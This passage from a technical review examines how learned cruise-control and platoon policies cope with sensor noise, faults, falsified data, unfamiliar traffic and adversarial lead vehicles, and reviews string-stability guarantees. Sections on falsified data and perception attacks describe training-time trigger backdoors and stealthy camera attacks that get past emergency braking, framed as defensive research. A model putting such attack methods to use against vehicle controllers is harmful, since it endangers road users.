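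In the test, 19 cars followed a leader that braked from 33 m/s at 3 m/s² for four seconds and later returned to its original speed. The errors in the measured gap and relative speed were independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 metres and 0.2 m/s, which are typical of good long-range radar. Each car's measurements of its own speed and acceleration were exact. The table shows how the noise affected the version that measures only the car ahead. Ni counts jerk of up to 0.9 m/s³ as comfortable and jerk above 2 m/s³ as an emergency manoeuvre.

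| Measurements and controller | Equal weights: comfortable | Equal weights: emergency | Gap-focused: comfortable | Gap-focused: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 94.8% | 0.2% | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| Noisy | 43.7% | 20.0% | 33.5% | 33.9% |
| Noisy, with a Kalman filter | 83.9% | 1.1% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Noisy, with a recurrent policy trained on noise | 84.1% | 2.5% | 74.9% | 2.0% |

The results without a filter are close to those expected from normally distributed jerk, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 m/s³ for equal weights and 2.1 m/s³ for the gap-focused policy. This suggests that sensor noise, not the leader's braking, caused most of the roughness. The gap-focused policy gave the smoother ride with exact measurements but the rougher one with noise, because it responds more strongly to every apparent gap error.

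Noise did much less harm to string stability. The platoon still damped the leader's slowdown, though less well than with exact measurements. A test that measured only how speed changes pass down the platoon would therefore have missed most of the harm.

Measuring the second car ahead improved comfort and damping when the data were exact. Ni assumed that these readings would be less accurate and tested errors with standard deviations of 0.5 to 2 metres in distance and 0.5 to 2 m/s in speed. With equal weights, the comfortable share fell from 99.4% to 41.0% at the lowest noise level and 18.5% at the highest. A Kalman filter raised these figures to 85.7% and 61.7% respectively.

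Ni also combined a Kalman filter for the car ahead with a recurrent policy for the second car. This kept about 99% of jerk values below the emergency threshold at every noise level, but the platoon damped disturbances less well when noise was high. Ni suggests that the policy then needs more readings to recognise that the second car has begun to brake, so it reacts later.

These tests favour the Kalman filter because it works best with independent, normally distributed errors. Real radar errors can persist for seconds, and then they act more like a bias, which a filter that assumes independent errors won't remove. Ni expects both the filtered and the recurrent designs to fail under other types of error. The thesis also leaves out lost detections, although Ni notes that a radar may often lose the second car ahead.

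### Does training with noise make a policy worse on clean data?

Training with noise can favor a policy that responds cautiously to each reading or waits for several. This caution is unnecessary when measurements are exact, so it seems likely to reduce performance somewhat. Mirwald and colleagues found a similar effect with lost messages, as most of their policies trained with message loss did slightly worse when communication was perfect.

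Ni's thesis doesn't settle the question for sensor noise because it doesn't test the noise-trained policies on exact measurements. It does show that these policies gained comfort but lost some stability. With the same noisy data, the gap-focused recurrent policy damped disturbances less well than the ordinary policy without a filter.

The recurrent policy with equal weights did even worse. The slowdown began to grow again from the 12th follower, and the last car overshot its original speed by more than 4 m/s. The ordinary policy with equal weights, trained on exact data, stayed string stable under the same noise.

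The difference may come from training rather than noise. The recurrent policies trained for four times as many steps as the ordinary ones. Their leaders also changed speed once per drive, while the ordinary policies' leaders held a constant speed. The recurrent policies may have overfitted to the kind of drive they trained on.

### Steady errors caused by hills and heavy vehicles

A car can settle at the wrong distance even when its sensors are accurate. On a 10-degree uphill slope, gravity reduces the car's acceleration by about 1.7 m/s². A policy that sets acceleration from the current gap error alone ordinarily adds none when the error is zero. If the policy adds 0.5 m/s² for each metre of error, the car falls back until the gap is 3.4 metres too long, where the added acceleration offsets gravity. On an equally steep descent, the gap would be 3.4 metres too short.

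Alves Neto and Mozelli (2022), in *Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this by having the network choose how fast the command changes:

new command = old command + network output × time step

Engineers call this integral action. The command keeps changing until the error disappears, and can then stay at 1.7 m/s² for as long as the hill lasts. The design limits the command to 3 m/s² in either direction.

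The network was trained with one leader and one follower, then tested in a platoon of ten vehicles with a target spacing of 10 metres. The tests changed the vehicles' masses by up to 300 kg and the lag in their engines and brakes by up to 0.1 seconds, and added a 10-degree slope. A conventional learned policy, trained with DDPG, kept a steady spacing error in these tests, but the policy with integral action did not.

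In another test, the platoon reached a 5-degree slope after 40 seconds, and the information flow topology changed after 80 seconds. Alves Neto and Mozelli summed the squared spacing errors of all nine followers over time.

| Change in the data each follower receives | Conventional learned policy | With integral action |
|---|---|---|
| From the car ahead only, to the car ahead and the leader | 533 | 112 |
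| From the two cars ahead and the leader, to the car ahead only | 1,030 | 4.6 |

Integral action reduced this total by a factor of about 4.5 to 220 across all 12 changes tested. The measure favours integral action because a small error that never disappears keeps adding to the total.

Integral action removes only the error that the sensor measures, so if the sensor reads 2 metres too long, the car still settles 2 metres too close. Alves Neto and Mozelli don't test measurement errors. Their method therefore solves a different problem from Ni's, and a car on a real road would need to handle both problems.

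### Uncertain detections and failed sensors

A car could also keep a longer distance when it trusts its sensors less. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Cooperative Learning Based Planning Strategy*, do this for cars that change lanes together. Their model adds random errors to the detected position, heading and speed of each vehicle. It doesn't assume a known distribution for these errors. Instead, it uses the confidence score that the lidar system gives each detection, from 0 to 1:

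safe distance = minimum distance + (1 − confidence) × largest lidar error

The car keeps 5.6 metres away when the minimum distance is 5 metres, the largest error is 2 metres and the confidence is 0.7. Poor radio links lower the confidence in detections shared by other cars. The policy uses a recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design in 20 simulated lane changes by three cars, and it succeeded in all of them. A version without the recurrent network succeeded in 95%, a cooperative model predictive controller in 90%, and a single-vehicle model predictive controller in 85%. These differences are small for 20 trials. Even if the full design and the single-vehicle controller were equally reliable, three failures among their 40 combined trials would all fall on the single-vehicle controller about one time in nine.

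The learned policy's clearest advantage was calculation speed. It took 6.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 120 and 180 milliseconds for the predictive controllers. Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the sensor errors or test the policy with exact data, so the results don't show how much error it can tolerate or how much performance it gives up for that tolerance.

A confidence score also doesn't protect against wrong measurements that get high scores. A frozen reading can keep its last score, and a constant range error doesn't necessarily lower the score.

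The evidence has a larger gap for cars in a platoon. In Shi's simulations, the sensor facing the vehicle ahead always works, and Jiang and colleagues also leave out sensor failure. Neither result shows what a learned CACC policy would do if its radar froze or lost the car ahead. Radar is the input the policy most needs when messages fail.

### Using reinforcement learning to find harmful faults

Testing every possible sensor fault is impractical, because a reading can go wrong by any amount at any time. Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, trained a program to look for the worst cases. The car they tested had a conventional ACC, and the program controlled only when the car's speed reading froze and at what value.

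In the test drive, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and later leaves the lane. The program receives this reward:

reward = (10 / distance)² + 0.1 × speed − time

Distance is in metres, speed in metres per second and time in seconds. The first term is worth 1 point at 10 metres and 25 points at 2 metres, so it strongly rewards the program for bringing the cars closer together. The other terms reward high speeds and early faults. Without the speed term, the program found fewer critical faults.

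| Search method | Simulations needed to find the first critical fault | Critical faults in 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 19 |

A fault counted as critical if the car came closer than its safe distance, so not all critical faults were crashes. In the one example that Moradi and colleagues plot, the car was too close for about eight seconds.

The 19 faults may also be similar to one another, since Moradi and colleagues note that the same fault values appeared repeatedly. A program can collect many points by returning to one weakness. The figures for random search are averages of only two runs, and both methods searched for a single type of fault in a single driving scene.

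This method of searching for faults would work equally well on a learned policy. Researchers have similarly trained a leading vehicle to provoke crashes. The search can reveal a dangerous fault, but finding none doesn't show that the controller is safe. Moradi and colleagues stress that a poorly chosen reward can make the program miss faults, and that a program set up for one scenario may not suit another.

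### Falsified data

Deliberately false data can do more harm than random noise of the same size, because the errors can all push in the same direction. Under the linear law, persistently adding 0.3 metres to the measured gap and 0.2 m/s to the measured relative speed brings the car about 0.55 metres closer to the one ahead. Each error is small enough to pass for ordinary noise. A policy trained with random noise has learned to handle errors that average out, so it may still follow false data whose errors persist in one direction.

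A learned policy may respond much more strongly to small errors in some situations than in others, and random-noise tests may miss those situations. Someone who tampers with training could also plant a trigger, a rare combination of inputs that makes the policy give a harmful command. The policy would drive normally at all other times, so testers would not detect the trigger from its average score.

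An attack on the neural network that detects the car ahead can give the controller a false distance or speed, even if the controller itself works as designed. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such attacks on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that runs on production cars. OpenPilot uses a neural network to interpret camera images, but conventional methods to plan and control the car's speed.

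In tests by Zhou and colleagues, false camera data made the car accelerate towards the vehicle ahead. Every attack caused a hazard in four high-risk scenarios without safety interventions. The researchers then added a simulated driver, collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. These protections stopped all the random attacks, but Zhou and colleagues' attack still succeeded in 82.6% of cases. Emergency braking offers limited protection because it often relies partly on the same detection of the car ahead.

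The study started from the OpenPilot simulator, which has no radar, so the car lacked a second measurement that might have contradicted the camera. The results show how much harm a false distance can do to a conventional ACC. They don't measure the weaknesses of a learned control policy, although such a policy would face the same danger if it relied on the same camera.

### TRACER: detecting implausible readings

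One way to limit the harm is to detect readings that don't fit normal driving and then hand control to a recovery policy, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *TRACER*. They tested their system on a conventional ACC that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which they fitted to data from production cars.

TRACER uses the IDM formula to calculate how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed. In sensible driving, acceleration should increase with a longer gap or a faster car ahead, and decrease as the car's own speed rises. Yang and colleagues recorded the range of each response in simulated driving without attacks. If the current readings put any response outside its range, the recovery policy takes over.

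The recovery policy learned by imitation, which means that it learned to copy examples of normal driving. It works in two steps:

1. A network takes the last eight sets of readings, which cover 0.8 seconds, and estimates the true gap and speeds.
2. The policy uses this estimate to choose the car's next speed.

Yang and colleagues trained one policy on clean examples and another on examples with added noise. They then adjusted the second policy to drive more like the clean examples and used it for recovery.

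The experiments tested six attacks, each lasting 30 seconds, on a circular road with six vehicles. The table shows the ratio of the attacked car's speed variation to that of the car ahead, which was 0.497 without an attack. The last column shows the average difference between the recovered gap and the gap without an attack.

| Effect of the attack | Ratio during the attack | Ratio after recovery | Average gap error after recovery |
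|---|---|---|---|
| The car's own speed reading freezes | 0.010 | 0.776 | 0.32 m |
| The ACC receives another vehicle's gap and relative speed | 1.010 | 0.544 | 0.28 m |
| The same false data also arrive late | 0.808 | 0.643 | 0.25 m |
| The ACC follows a more distant vehicle | 13.724 | 0.782 | 0.21 m |
| Random errors alter the acceleration command | 19.949 | 0.336 | 0.29 m |
| Random errors alter the gap and relative speed | 2.959 | 0.399 | 0.41 m |

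TRACER detected the attack in all ten trials of each of the six types. Detection took less than 0.1 seconds for five types, but an average of 8.68 seconds for the sixth, a frozen speed reading. In steady driving, a frozen speed is almost correct, so nothing looks wrong until the car's real speed has changed. Moradi and colleagues found that this same type of fault could bring a car too close to the one ahead.

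Training with noise generally helped the recovery policy under attack. Without the final adjustment, the noise-trained policy had a smaller gap error than the clean-trained one in five of the six attacks. Too much noise made recovery worse, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gave the most consistent results. Yang and colleagues ran these comparisons only under attack, so the results don't show how training with noise affects performance on clean data.

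TRACER may have detected attacks quickly partly because the test traffic was so steady. The published errors imply that, without an attack, the car's gap averaged about 33.7 metres and never fell below 33.4, so TRACER can set very narrow limits. When an attack altered the acceleration command, for example, TRACER reacted within 0.1 seconds, in which even a 5 m/s² error in acceleration changes the car's speed by only 0.5 m/s.

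Limits this narrow could cause false alarms in ordinary traffic, where drivers merge and change speed, but wider limits would let more false readings through. Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether any setting would detect attacks quickly without interrupting normal driving.

Steady traffic also makes recovery easier, since a policy that returns to its usual speed will be nearly right. Recovery would be much harder if the car ahead braked sharply during an attack, because the policy would have to infer from false readings that the braking was real.

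Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simulated cars and attacks they had defined in advance, and plan to study new attacks and attacks on several vehicles at once. TRACER would also need changes to protect a learned controller. A program can calculate how strongly a network responds to each input, but those responses may not be sensible even in normal driving. For example, a network might brake slightly harder in some situations as the gap grows, and TRACER would treat that as an attack even though every reading was correct.

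## What happens in traffic or vehicles unlike those seen in training?

A policy is trained only on the gaps, speeds, vehicles and manoeuvres that its simulator produces. Researchers call anything outside that range out-of-distribution. A car can meet such conditions even when its sensors and radio work, for example when another driver cuts in or when its brakes are weaker than the simulated ones. Most experiments on this problem test learned ACC in cars without radios, but a CACC policy trained in the same way would have the same problem.

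### Cut-ins and inaccurate vehicle models

*Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) tests a DDPG policy against model predictive control (MPC). Ten times a second, MPC uses its vehicle model to calculate the best commands for the next five seconds, then applies only the first. The policy does most of its computing in training, so on the road it only has to turn three inputs into a command.

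Both controllers had a target time gap of 1 second and used the same simple model, in which the car's acceleration follows the command with a lag of 0.1 seconds. They minimised the same objective, which weights the gap error, the size of the command and the jerk equally. The policy was trained on 20-second drives behind a car at constant speed, starting with a gap error between −5 and 5 metres.

Lin and colleagues tested both controllers from 75 starting points inside that range and from 75 cut-ins, in which the gap was 10 to 20 metres too short. They compared the costs with an optimum they found by planning the whole drive at once.

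| Initial gap error | Cost of the learned policy | Cost of MPC |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to 5 m | 5.8% above the optimum | 0.1% below |
| −20 to −10 m | 17.2% above the optimum | Equal to the optimum |

The policy's extra cost grew as the starting gap moved further from the training range. Lin and colleagues compare this to a fitted curve, which can be accurate near the data points and wrong beyond them. MPC doesn't have this problem because it makes a new plan for each gap. But the test conditions were ideal for MPC, because its model of the car matched the simulated car exactly. The cost also has no term for a crash, so the 17.2% doesn't measure how much more dangerous the policy became.

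The result changed when the simulated car no longer matched the model. With a delay of up to 0.2 seconds before commands took effect, the two controllers had similar costs. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, typical of trucks with combustion engines, MPC oscillated and its cost rose sharply, while the policy still settled at the correct gap.

Lin and colleagues then used a detailed model of a 2015 Toyota Prius, with a 0.2-second delay, a limit on engine power and switches between electric and hybrid driving. The car ahead followed three standard speed profiles.

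| Speed profile | Extra cost of MPC over the policy | Most the car was too close: policy / MPC | Largest jerk: policy / MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (HWFET) | 52.2% | 0.9 m / 0.6 m | 2.8 / 13.7 m/s³ |
| City (FTP-75) | 7.5% | 1.3 m / 0.8 m | 13.7 / 24.0 m/s³ |
| Aggressive (US06) | 22.2% | 2.2 m / 1.2 m | 22.6 / 31.3 m/s³ |

MPC kept the safer distance on all three profiles but scored worse because its driving was rougher. A cost function that gave more weight to the gap could have reversed the ranking.

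The two results are compatible because MPC depends on the accuracy of its model, while the policy depends on the range of situations in its training. MPC can start from any gap if its model is right, but a wrong model makes every plan worse. With a 0.4-second delay, the car hasn't yet responded to the last four commands when MPC plans the next one, so MPC issues stronger commands than the car needs and later has to correct for them. The policy was trained on the same inaccurate model, but its responses were gentler, which probably made the delay less harmful. Lin and colleagues don't establish the reason, and they don't test a cut-in on the detailed Prius model, where both weaknesses would matter at once.

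The MPC was also basic. Its model could have included the delay, just as state augmentation lets a policy allow for one. In the speed-profile tests, it assumed at every step that the car ahead would hold its speed. In CACC, a message would report that car's acceleration, and MPC could use that value directly in its plan. However, the policy clearly needs less computing time, taking 0.7 seconds for one 20-second test drive compared with 182 seconds for MPC.

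Later work in other fields gives mixed support to the idea that learned policies tolerate model errors. *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies signals that control entry to motorways. When the prediction model was wrong, MPC combined with a DDPG policy kept queues within their limits better than MPC without a learned part, but MPC combined with another learning algorithm compensated less well for the error. By contrast, *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, on a real race car, a policy trained in a simulator without steering and powertrain lag steered late and drove significantly slower than one trained with the lag.

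### Weaker brakes and less grip

In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) tested a learned driving policy on a simulated car whose mass, air resistance, engine, brakes and tyre grip varied more widely than in training. The car drives third in a platoon, uses only its own sensors and tries to smooth out speed changes for the human drivers behind it.

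The brakes differed most between training and the test. In training, they could slow a 1,000 kg car at 9 to 18 m/s² before tyre grip became the limit, which is more than most real cars can manage. In the test, the range was 3.6 to 9 m/s², so almost every test car had weaker brakes than any car in training.

Each policy had to keep a safety cost below 20. The oscillation ratio compares the car's speed variation with that of the car ahead, and lower is better.

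| Policy | Safety cost: training | Safety cost: test | Oscillation ratio: training | Oscillation ratio: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one standard car | 19.3 | 31.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Trained on varied cars | 15.4 | 21.6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Trained with worst-case input errors | 21.0 | 27.8 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Trained with a pessimistic safety margin | 15.6 | 18.5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Adapts while driving | 14.0 | 16.8 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

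The safety cost of the policy trained on one car rose by 61%, but its average oscillation ratio rose by only 11%. Measuring only smoothness would have missed most of the deterioration, as it would have in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Ni.

Varying the car in training helped considerably, but not quite enough to meet the limit. The adaptive policy also estimates what kind of car it is driving. A network summarises how the car has responded to recent commands and passes this summary to the policy as an extra input. At first, when the summary is unreliable, the policy evaluates each action by the worst costs it might lead to. As data accumulate, it gradually shifts to using the average cost.

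Han and Feng prove a bound on the safety cost for vehicles inside the training range. The weakest brakes in the test fall outside that range, so the proof doesn't cover them and the evidence for them is experimental. The method also assumes that the vehicle and road stay the same during a drive. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as a patch of ice, to future work.

### Longer platoons and stop-and-go traffic

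A CACC policy may also have to work in a platoon of a different length. Jiang and colleagues trained their communicating policy with 10 cars and tested it with 20 without retraining.

| Controller | Cars in training | Cars in the test | TTC below 4 s (count) | TTC below 1.5 s (count) | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | – | 10 | 201.6 | 78.7 | 0.667 |
| IDM | – | 20 | 355.9 | 194.2 | 0.713 |
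| MADDPG | 10 | 10 | 298.6 | 86.6 | 0.492 |
| MADDPG | 20 | 20 | 325.1 | 117.3 | 0.569 |
| CA-DDPG | 10 | 10 | 106.3 | 61.2 | 0.498 |
| CA-DDPG | 10 | 20 | 189.2 | 113.1 | 0.521 |
| DDPG | 1 | 20 | 273.9 | 84.7 | 0.581 |

The number of dangerous moments under CA-DDPG rose by 78% at the 4-second threshold and by 85% at 1.5 seconds. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the counts are totals for the whole platoon or averages per car. Totals seem more likely, because the count at 4 seconds also rose by 77% under IDM, a fixed formula in which each car responds only to the one ahead. If they are totals, the number per car fell slightly, from 10.6 to 9.5 at 4 seconds and from 6.1 to 5.7 at 1.5 seconds. If they are averages, each car had nearly twice as many dangerous moments.

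On either reading, the policy coped with the longer platoon about as well as IDM or better. With 20 cars, however, plain DDPG had fewer severe moments (below 1.5 seconds) than CA-DDPG, 84.7 against 113.1, although the errors in the DDPG row for ten cars make this row hard to trust too. The simulation also becomes less realistic as the platoon grows. With 20 cars, a message must make 38 hops within one 0.1-second step, or one every 2.6 milliseconds.

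Jiang and colleagues also tested a stop-and-go drive with sharper speed changes than the training data contained.

| Controller | TTC below 4 s (count) | TTC below 1.5 s (count) | Damping ratio | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 6 | 2 | 0.683 | 24.5 m/s |
| DDPG | 8 | 1 | 0.451 | 24.4 m/s |
| CA-DDPG | 4 | 0 | 0.332 | 24.5 m/s |

These counts are too small to rank the controllers by safety. If each count is one time step, DDPG and CA-DDPG differ by only 0.4 seconds of driving at the 4-second threshold. The improvement in damping is larger, but it too seems to come from a single scenario. The average speed of about 88 km/h suggests a motorway drive with abrupt slowdowns, not a traffic jam. Both learned policies also add corrections to IDM, which may keep their driving reasonable in situations not seen in training.

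### Emergencies missing from training

A policy trained in simulated traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) can handle emergencies badly because it seldom meets them in training. IDM cars brake smoothly and rarely have to stop hard. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a highway policy in this kind of traffic. They then ran 1,000 drives in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the learning car's brakes were weaker than in training. The policy crashed in 996 of them, although braking could still have prevented a crash from every starting position.

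A second policy was trained among other cars that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. In training, 80% of drives started in positions where a crash was still avoidable, and the strength of the brakes was fixed. This policy had no crashes in 1,000 drives with emergency stops.

Prebet and colleagues then used a program that searches mathematically for unsafe decisions across all the inputs a network could receive. It returned 11,059 regions of inputs. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard. Braking would have prevented all but 181 of the crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those under hard braking, and these exceptions came from the simulator's coarse time steps. The figures don't give a crash rate for normal driving, because the program chose starting positions that were dangerous.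 But they show that 1,000 successful drives can reveal little about situations the drives don't include.

### A lead vehicle that learns to cause crashes

An easier way to find such situations is to train another car to create them. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead vehicle to do this in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*. Its reward was 1 divided by the follower's headway in seconds, capped at 100, so it learned to bring the follower as close as possible. Unlike the attackers in the previous section, it didn't falsify any data and could affect the follower only through its own driving.

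The lead vehicle could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², so a careful follower should have been able to avoid hitting it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, on a road so slippery that the follower can brake at only 3.9 m/s². If the leader brakes as hard as it can to 12 m/s and the follower brakes immediately, the gap shrinks by about 14 metres.

The team tested two existing policies, both designed to keep a 2-second headway. One had learned by imitating a simulated expert driver and the other by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average number of crashes while the lead vehicle trained for 2,500 drives of up to five minutes each.

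| Lead vehicle's speed | Imitation-learned follower | Reinforcement-learned follower |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (the followers' training range) | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In 50,000 drives each, the follower trained by imitation learning crashed 11,227 times and the one trained by reinforcement learning crashed 16 times. The reinforcement-learning follower crashed only when the car ahead could exceed the highest speed the follower was trained on.

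In ordinary testing, the imitation-learned follower had looked safer. Neither follower crashed in ten hours of simulated driving that included emergency manoeuvres, but its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the other's fell to 1.11. However, it kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded 2 seconds, even if the leader was already slowing. The lead vehicle learned to pull away, wait for the follower to speed up towards it and then brake as hard as it could.

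This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning generally produces safer followers, because Kuutti and colleagues tested only one policy of each type, and the reinforcement-learned one also had a memory and received its own acceleration as an input. The count of sixteen crashes may also understate that policy's weaknesses. At leader speeds of 17 to 35 m/s, the first crash came after an average of 2,451 of the 2,500 drives, so a longer search might have found many more.

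Hand-designed controllers are also vulnerable. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) searched for ways a lead driver could make a line of conventional ACC cars crash into one another while avoiding being hit. In earlier searches, they had found successful attacks that used only braking. This time they allowed any sequence of braking and acceleration, and found further attacks.

### Retraining against hostile drivers

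Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, tried to remove the weakness by retraining the imitation-learned follower against hostile lead vehicles that kept learning at the same time. They ran up to 50 simulations in parallel, each with its own lead vehicle. To stop the follower from forgetting how to drive normally, they penalised it for acting differently from the original policy.

They then trained five new lead vehicles against each finished follower. The table gives the average number of crashes in 2,500 drives, with leader speeds of 12 to 30 m/s.

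| Follower | Crashes against new adversaries | Average headway in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 1.99 s |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty for changing | 0 | 21.08 s |
| One fixed adversary | 2,490 | 3.30 s |
| One learning adversary | 1,150 | 2.02 s |
| 5 learning adversaries | 456 | 1.99 s |
| 10 learning adversaries | 224 | 1.99 s |
| 25 learning adversaries | 78 | 1.99 s |
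| 50 learning adversaries | 320 | 1.99 s |

Training against 25 adversaries cut crashes by 90% without affecting ordinary driving. The follower became worse than before when trained against only one adversary, because it learned to counter a single tactic. The follower with no crashes avoided them by staying almost 600 metres behind, which is too far to be useful in a platoon. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that training against 50 adversaries worked less well than training against 25 because the total number of training drives stayed at 2,500, which left only 50 for each adversary.

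Even the best retrained follower crashed in about 3% of drives. The reinforcement-learned follower in the 2020 study had no crashes in the same speed range, although it had never trained against an adversary. ARC therefore improved one weak policy considerably, but the experiment doesn't show how much ARC would improve a stronger one.

Work in 2025 and 2026 extended both the retraining and the search to general driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy among IDM cars, trains adversaries against it and then retrains the policy among those adversaries. The adversaries are fixed during this retraining, so the policy could overfit to them, as happened with a fixed opponent in ARC.

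*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests its method with and without a component called IPL. Adding IPL lowered the crash rate against the method's own adversaries from 42.3% to 32.3%, and also lowered it in three other kinds of difficult traffic. In replayed ordinary traffic, the crash rate was 18.7% with IPL and 16.0% without, a difference within the spread of the results. These tasks are much harder than following a car, but the crash rates suggest that adversarial training still leaves many failures.

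*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses language models to write dangerous scenarios. Its search produced about 62 avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios against one learned driving system. No other search method was tested on that system, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the search and how much from the driving system. None of these recent studies tests a CACC platoon.

### How a data fault can lead to unfamiliar conditions

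A sensor or radio fault can push a car into situations that were not in its policy's training, so the policy may still control the car poorly after the fault ends. This is an inference, because no published experiment on learned CACC appears to impose a fault, restore correct data and measure how well the policy then recovers.

Suppose a car using the policy of Lin and colleagues is at the correct gap when its readings freeze and the car ahead starts braking at 5 m/s². The follower holds its speed, so after one second the speeds differ by 5 m/s, the largest difference at the start of any training drive. After 1.5 seconds the difference is 7.5 m/s and the gap is 5.6 metres too short, both outside the range of starting values used in training. When the sensor recovers, every reading is correct, but training may have included few such values.

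There is some evidence that a policy can drive badly from an unfamiliar position even with perfect data. Performance fell moderately in the cut-ins that Lin and colleagues studied. Prebet and colleagues found a severe loss of performance in ordinary traffic, with crashes that began in positions from which braking would have prevented them.

Mirwald and colleagues came close to testing the whole sequence with bursts of lost messages. But they stopped each drive once the gap or the speed difference grew too large, so their results can't show whether the policy would have recovered. If a policy has a memory, false readings could also influence its commands for some time after the sensor starts working again.

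Falling back to ACC can create the same difficulty. A car that switches from a time gap of 0.6 seconds to 1.1 seconds at 30 m/s is immediately 15 metres closer than its new target gap. That error is in the middle of the cut-in range that Lin and colleagues tested, and three times the largest gap error at the start of their policy's training drives. A learned fallback would therefore need training that starts from CACC distances, or a target gap that grows gradually after the switch.

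## Can any design guarantee safe behaviour when data fail?

No set of test drives can cover every gap, speed and fault. Some researchers therefore restrict what a learned policy can do, so that they can prove how it behaves in every drive that meets certain assumptions, which usually include correct and timely data. One proof covers the random loss of both radio and radar data, but the controller it covers does not use learning.

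### A policy that chooses only the gains

Yi, Xu and Wang (2026), in *An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control*, keep the linear law and use a neural network to set its gains. At every step, a TD3 policy receives the gap error, the relative speed and the predecessor's acceleration, which arrives by radio 0.2 seconds late. The policy outputs the gains kₚ, kᵥ and kₐ, and the linear law uses them to compute an acceleration. Unlike the gains-only designs of Chu and colleagues, this one keeps the radio term.

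Before the car uses the gains, a program checks them against a condition for string stability. With τ for the lag in the engine and brakes, h for the time gap and δ for the radio delay, the program calculates three numbers:

A = τ² + kᵥkₐδ³/3

B = 1 − 2τ(h·kₚ + kᵥ) − kₐ² − 2kᵥkₐδ − kₚkₐδ²

C = kₚ(h²kₚ + 2h·kᵥ + 2kₐ − 2)

The gains pass if all three numbers are at least zero, or if B² ≤ 4AC. Either test keeps A·ω⁴ + B·ω² + C from going below zero at any frequency ω, so no oscillation grows from one car to the next. (The published formula for B attaches h to kᵥ instead of kₚ and has the opposite sign on the last term. Both look like misprints, and they make little difference at the time gap of 1.1 seconds that Yi and colleagues use. The terms with δ come from an approximation that works best for slow oscillations.)

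If the gains fail, the program tries nearby values, widening the range until it finds a set that passes. If it reaches its search limit first, the car uses the original gains even though they failed, so the guarantee depends on the search succeeding. In the published tests, the gains passed at every step.

Those tests used 386 recorded drives from the I-80 freeway. In the table, the danger score adds up how far the time to collision falls below 3 seconds and for how long. Lower values are better in every column except the second.

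| Controller | Damping ratio | Drives in which the car damped the disturbance | Danger score | Mean squared jerk (m²/s⁶) | Headway (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gains with the check | 0.71 | 98% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| TD3, direct acceleration | 0.88 | 79% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| DDPG, direct acceleration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.39 |
| Linear CACC, fixed gains | 1.01 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.44 |
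| Human drivers | 1.04 | 48% | 9.13 | 0.68 | 1.65 |

The learned gains beat both direct policies on every measure except headway, where the difference is 0.02 seconds. The comparison with linear CACC is less informative, because its fixed gains failed the stability check at every step. Fixed gains that pass the check would have made a fairer comparison, and many exist at a headway of 1.1 seconds.

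### When the gains change or the data fail

The condition assumes that the car's gains never change. If the gains at one step meet it, the platoon would be string stable as long as the car kept those gains, but the condition doesn't show what happens if they change at the next step.

Suppose the car ahead holds a steady speed, and the following car matches that speed but is 2 metres too far back. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, kᵥ = 0.5 and kₐ = 0.7, the gains pass the check whether kₚ is 0.2 or 0.6. A policy that alternated between those two values would swing its acceleration command between 0.4 and 1.2 m/s², disturbing the cars behind even though the car ahead had kept a steady speed. To rule this out, a proof would need either a limit on how fast the gains can change or a single measure of disturbance energy that shrinks under every permitted set of gains.

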